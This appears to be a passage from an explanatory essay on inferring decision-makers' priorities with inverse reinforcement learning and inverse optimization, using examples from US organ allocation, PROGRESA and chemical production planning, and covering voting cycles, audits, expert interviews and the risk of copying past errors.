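Even a fully informed choice can reveal less than it seems to. The abstract of *Private and Public Preferences* gives the example of someone who joins a riot against the government. The person prefers rioting to not rioting, but perhaps only because they think it's dangerous not to join. Similarly, in 2025 the OPTN's lung committee recommended no change, and most members then chose a 15% weight on efficiency only as a fallback. The board later adopted the 15% weight, and someone who saw only that result might conclude that the committee had come to value efficiency more.

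### What a committee can intend

When several people write a rule, they may not share a single intention. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* examined 127 articles on US organ allocation and found no common ethical standard, because a separate committee had developed the system for each organ. For example, urgency counts for more with livers than with kidneys. The review also concluded that the scores lack explicit goals and clear reasons for including particular variables. If a committee never considered how much benefit should offset a day of need, there is no intended exchange rate for an analyst to recover.

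Weights can differ between organs even when the values behind them don't conflict. The review acknowledges that organs may need different criteria because the available treatments differ. Dialysis can keep many kidney patients alive while they wait, so the same concern for preventing deaths could justify less emphasis on urgency for kidneys than for livers.

A vote can also produce priorities that most members reject. Suppose three committee members value a day of need at 1, 5 and 12 days of benefit, and they vote on every pair of patients. If the needier patient has 100 fewer days left and the other would gain 800 more, the first two members choose the patient with the larger benefit. On any such pair, the majority's choice matches that of the member whose rate is 5. An analyst would therefore recover a rate of 5 from a consistent record, although two of the three members disagree with it.

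With a third criterion, such as waiting time, the votes may be inconsistent. Three members might rank three patients in the orders P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q. A majority then prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P. LORI could infer a threshold from this cycle even if every member used a simple additive score.

The most practical evidence of a committee's intention is the aim it formally adopted and the reasons it recorded at the time. Miller's briefing on the new lung score gives such reasons for each weight, and shows that the 5% for blood type was only meant to make allocation fair between blood types. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* points out that data scientists also have room to determine allocation rules, alongside the official guidelines. Their choice of a baseline or a time horizon can change who comes first without anyone deciding that it should.

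### What the methods' developers claim

Most of the developers claim less than words such as "preference" and "belief" might suggest. In the study of 25 years of liver allocation, Hüyük and colleagues state that their method "does not claim to identify the real intentions of an agent", because people are complex and have limited rationality. The method describes how an agent is "effectively behaving", and investigators can compare that description with a hypothesis. In the LORI study, Hüyük and colleagues say they look for the most accurate ordered rewards without assuming that any such rewards represent the choices exactly.

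Björkegren and colleagues describe their estimates as the preferences consistent with a policy. These may differ from the policymaker's own preferences because the policymaker was mistaken about who would gain or because the model omits a relevant factor. For example, if officials were biased against a racial group and the analyst left race out, the bias could appear as a preference for a particular income level. When a policy is negotiated rather than set by one policymaker, Björkegren and colleagues interpret the estimates as social preferences consistent with the final allocation. These preferences describe the outcome, and the negotiators may not have shared any of them.

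### Audits, drift and implied trade-offs

Auditors can avoid the problem of hidden intentions by comparing choices with a published aim. Hüyük and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical guideline under which clinicians should give more weight to two patient features. The fitted weights show that only one feature gained importance, so the people who wrote the guideline know which part to revise.

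The US rules for allocating donor hearts show why such audits are useful. In 2018, the OPTN replaced three priority levels with six to better identify the sickest patients. A patient's level depends largely on the treatment they receive. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, doctors then used balloon pumps and other short-term devices much more, partly because patients on them ranked higher. A model of the allocation choices would show a strong priority for patients on devices. Auditors could compare this priority with the aim of helping the sickest and check whether patients on devices were still as ill as those on devices before the change.

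The same approach can detect drift if the auditors decide beforehand what they expect to find. For lungs, the 2026 change should raise the weight on distance without changing the balance between the two survival measures. If that balance changed in the transplant records but not in the match runs, the cause would be something that happens after the ranking.

Analysts can also show an implied trade-off to the people responsible for a policy, who may endorse or correct it. Björkegren and colleagues call their method a tool for "course correction". They estimated that if PROGRESA had given every household's gains equal weight, average consumption would have been about 2% higher, but monthly sick days per child would have risen from 0.637 to 0.655. If only school attendance had counted, the programme would have favoured richer households and reduced missed school days from 0.168 to 0.140 a month.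 An official who ranks schooling first might reconsider after seeing that this would favour richer households.

The trade-off has to be one the policy actually makes. The fitted lung score lets distance offset urgency within a zone, although the rule itself gave distance no weight there. A committee that objected to this trade-off would be objecting to the fitted score rather than the policy.

### Asking the decision-maker

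*Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether consulting a decision-maker can expose errors in recovered priorities. The team worked with the manufacturer Dow on a chemical plant that makes eight products in a fixed sequence. Planners there decide how long to make each product before moving to the next. After interviewing a planner, the team listed seven things that planners might want to minimise, including storage costs, stock outside target ranges, irregular production cycles and gaps in production. They then modelled the planners' objective as minimising a weighted sum of the seven.

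For any set of weights, a computer can find the cheapest feasible plan and compare it with the one the planner chose:

shortfall = cost of the planner's plan − cost of the cheapest feasible plan

The team looked for weights that made the total shortfall small across 50 past plans, with a penalty to discourage unnecessary weights. When tested on 20 other plans, the model with all seven objectives predicted stock levels better than models with five objectives or with storage costs alone.

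Dixit and colleagues turned the fitted weights into 11 hypotheses about how planners think and put them to an expert planner, who accepted nine and rejected two. One of the rejected hypotheses was that planners care more about stock at the end of a production run than at the start. The planner said that the start matters more, if anything, because there will be chances to revise the plan before the end. When the team let the weights vary over the planning period, stock at the start received more weight than stock at the end, consistent with the planner's view. The original weights had been misleading because the model applied the same priorities to the near and distant future.

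The other rejected hypothesis was that planners balance production gaps against stock levels. The planner said they almost never leave the plant idle on purpose. But the past plans contained a few short gaps, possibly for outside reasons, and the model could fit them only by giving gaps a fairly small penalty. The same problem arises when a liver goes to a less needy patient because the needier one is too far away. The planner could identify the problem from experience, but it was not visible in the fitted weights.

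Storage costs received a weight of zero, and the planner confirmed that planners never calculate them. They still matter, because planners limit them indirectly by keeping stock within target ranges. A low weight on benefit in liver allocation could have a similar explanation. If doctors keep patients who would gain little off the waiting list, benefit may hardly affect the choice between those who remain, even if the doctors care about it a great deal.

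The interview was a limited test. Several planners had produced the plans, but the team treated them as one decision-maker and consulted one expert. Almost any planner would accept some of the hypotheses, such as the importance of avoiding shortages. Most hypotheses concerned which objective mattered more, and none tested the exact size of a weight. The expert agreed that some products matter more than others, but the team did not learn whether the products with high fitted weights were the right ones. A high weight might instead mean that forecasts had regularly underestimated demand for that product.

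Transplant officials could likewise agree that need comes before benefit without endorsing a 65-day threshold. A more demanding test would be to have them decide specific cases before seeing any fitted priorities, ideally cases where LORI and the single reward put different patients first. Even then, their answers would show only what they think now. If they endorsed the recovered priority, it would become a stated priority from then on, but this wouldn't prove that anyone had intended it when the choices were made.

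### Copying past errors

Mistaking a recovered priority for an intended value does more damage when an automated system acts on that priority. A system that maximises a reward fitted to past behaviour will tend to repeat that behaviour, including its mistakes. Hüyük and colleagues say that conventional inverse reinforcement learning can at best lead to policies that mimic the flawed decisions in the data.

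Suppose doctors want to give each organ to whoever would gain the most, but they underestimate the gains of one group by half. If a patient from that group would gain 800 days, the doctors expect 400 and give the organ to someone who would gain 600. An analyst with accurate forecasts sees that patients in the group come first only when they would gain more than twice as much as others, and infers that the doctors give the group's gains a weight of one half. A new system that uses this weight with accurate forecasts scores the patient at 0.5 × 800 = 400 and makes the same choice as the doctors. The forecasting error is now part of the system's values, so better forecasts can't correct it. If the system used the weight with the doctors' old forecasts, the patient would score only 200, and members of the group would need to gain more than four times as much as others to come first.

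US liver cancer patients could benefit from the same kind of mistake. A system trained on transplants from 2010 to 2019 would learn to favour them more than their need or benefit justified, and would keep doing so after the OPTN reduced their exception points.

One way to avoid copying errors is to ask experts which past decisions were better and learn from their judgements. LORI was designed to learn from such comparisons, and in simulated cancer treatment its policy usually did better than the clinicians'. The comparisons for livers, however, came from the allocations themselves and contained the same errors.

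Bayesian ICB instead estimates the weights that a learning agent is moving towards. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that these weights could become a new guideline that improves on past decisions. In their simulations, the error in the estimated weights was between 0.12 and 0.25, compared with 0.48 for assuming equal weights. A version of T-REX that treated later decisions as better than earlier ones had errors above 1.4, partly because patients who arrive later may be sicker however good the decisions are. But most of the simulated agents were learning the true weights or already had them. Real hospitals might all make the same mistake for 25 years, and the estimated weights would then include it.
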